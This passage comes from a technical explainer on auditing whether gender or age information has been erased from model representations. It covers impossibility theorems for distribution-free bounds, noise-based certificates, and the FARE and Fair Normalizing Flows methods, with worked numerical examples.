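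Some controls test only one step of the analysis. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured how sharply a model's loss rises along different directions. The fitting procedure returned exponents of 2.00 and 4.00 on artificial curves whose true exponents were 2 and 4, and about 2.00 on all the real directions. These results support the conclusion that none of those directions was unusually flat, but they don't test whether Nadaf chose the right directions.

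Brännvall and colleagues want regulators to ask for this kind of evidence when an organisation releases data as anonymous. A failed attempt to identify people may mean that the data are safe or that the attempt was too weak. They propose validating each test on cases with a known answer and reporting its detection limit, bias and uncertainty, as laboratories do for other measurements. Readers need these figures to judge how strongly a failed attempt suggests that the data are safe.

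### No assumption-free bound covers every classifier

Without further assumptions, an auditor with continuous data cannot put a useful upper bound on the best accuracy that any classifier, tested or not, could reach. That accuracy is ½ plus half the total variation distance between the women's and the men's vectors, so bounding it requires an upper bound on the distance. Hore and Barber (2026), in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*, prove that any method for computing such a bound that is valid for all distributions must return the maximum distance of 1 at least 95% of the time, even if the two distributions are identical.

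Their result holds because a finite sample can't rule out an extremely detailed difference between the groups. Suppose the erased vectors have the same continuous distribution for women and men. Then imagine a second world in which someone draws a trillion vectors for women and a trillion for men from that distribution, and gives each new person a random vector from the appropriate list. The lists have no vector in common, so a classifier that had memorised them would always be right. But a sample of 400 people would look the same in both worlds unless a vector appeared twice. A bound that is valid in the second world must allow for 100% accuracy there, so it must also allow for it in the first.

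The theorem holds for any sample size and even for vectors with a single coordinate. Finite numerical precision hardly helps, although it limits a stored vector to finitely many possible values. Hore and Barber cite results showing that, with K possible values, even distinguishing identical distributions from clearly different ones takes a number of examples that grows as K^(2/3), and K is astronomically large for a vector of 768 numbers.

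Lower bounds are much easier to get than upper bounds, because the score of any fixed probe provides one. An auditor can therefore prove a leak without assumptions, but can't prove its absence in the same way.

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) proves a different limit. Without assumptions about the distribution, a high-confidence lower bound on mutual information from N examples can't be much larger than 2 ln N + 5 nats. This prevents researchers from certifying that two variables share hundreds of bits. The limit doesn't matter for a concept with two values, because the mutual information then can't exceed 0.69 nats.

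### Adding noise before release

Hore and Barber get around their own theorem by adding independent random noise of a chosen size to every vector and bounding the total variation distance between the noisy distributions. The noise hides differences that are too fine for a sample to reveal. If an engineer releases only the noisy vectors, the bound covers every classifier that anyone could apply to them.

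The upper bound is the distance between the two noisy samples plus an allowance for sampling error. With 200 women and 200 men, the allowance is 0.12, which adds 6 percentage points to the highest possible accuracy. With 20,000 of each, the allowance adds about 0.6 percentage points.

Choosing the amount of noise is harder. In high dimensions, vectors tend to be far apart, so a little noise leaves the two samples almost completely separate even when their distributions are the same, and the bound stays close to 100%. Enough noise will always bring the bound down, but it may also destroy the information about occupation that the vectors should keep. Hore and Barber show that the difficulty depends on the number of dimensions along which the data actually vary, so the method may work for vectors that lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. The engineer must also release each person's vector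 only once, because averaging several noisy copies would reduce the noise.

### Certificates from restricted encoders

*FARE*, by Jovanović and colleagues, avoids the problem by allowing only a small number of different representations. A decision tree sorts people into k groups, or cells, and everyone in a cell receives the same vector. A classifier can then do no better than learn which gender is more common in each cell. The certificate requires three steps, with error probabilities that add up to 5%:

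1. Bound the overall shares of women and men.
2. Use separate data to compute an upper bound on the best accuracy within each cell, with a correction so that all k bounds hold together.
3. Bound the average over the cells, allowing for uncertainty in how many people belong to each.

The result is an upper bound on the balanced accuracy of every possible classifier, where balanced accuracy is the average of a classifier's accuracies on the two groups. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the data, but the people in the certification data must be a random sample of those who will appear later.

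The number of cells largely determines how useful the bound is. Suppose 10,000 biographies are spread evenly over 10 cells, with equal numbers of women and men in each. If step 2 has an error probability of 4%, it gives a bound of about 54.6%. With 100 cells, each cell has only 100 biographies, and the bound rises to about 67.7%. Fewer cells give a tighter bound but preserve less information for other tasks.

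Jovanović and colleagues observed this trade-off on health insurance data, from which they tried to remove age. In one case, a classifier's predictions of a health outcome differed between the two age groups by 26.2 percentage points, and the certificate guaranteed that no classifier could exceed 39.1 points. They trained 24 other classifiers, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and none exceeded the bound. But a gap of 39.1 points still allows someone to predict the age group with a balanced accuracy of almost 70%, so the certificate is far from showing that age was removed. On another task, tightening the certificate from 48 to 12 points lowered the highest possible accuracy for predicting age from 74% to 56%, but it also lowered the accuracy of the useful prediction from 67.4% to 63.0%.

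The certificate applies only to the cell vectors. An auditor can't sort LEACE's output into cells, certify the cells and then release the continuous vectors, because those may contain information about gender that the cells don't. *FARE* was also designed for tables of personal data, and sorting hundreds of coordinates from a language model into a few cells would probably make them much less useful.

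*Fair Normalizing Flows* keeps the representations continuous. It trains two invertible networks, one for each group, so that their outputs have similar distributions. Because the networks are invertible, anyone who knows the probability density of each group's original data can calculate the density of its outputs exactly. They can then use the two output densities to calculate the total variation distance between the groups and the highest accuracy any classifier could reach in predicting the group.

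The guarantee is exact only if the original densities are known. Otherwise, it holds for estimated densities, which may differ from the real ones. In the paper's experiments, the calculated bounds also held for attacks on the real data, but those data were tables with far fewer columns than a BERT vector has coordinates. Jovanović and colleagues point out that estimating a density with high confidence requires restrictive assumptions about its smoothness. The method also chooses a network according to each person's group, so it can't erase gender from a biography whose subject's gender is unknown.
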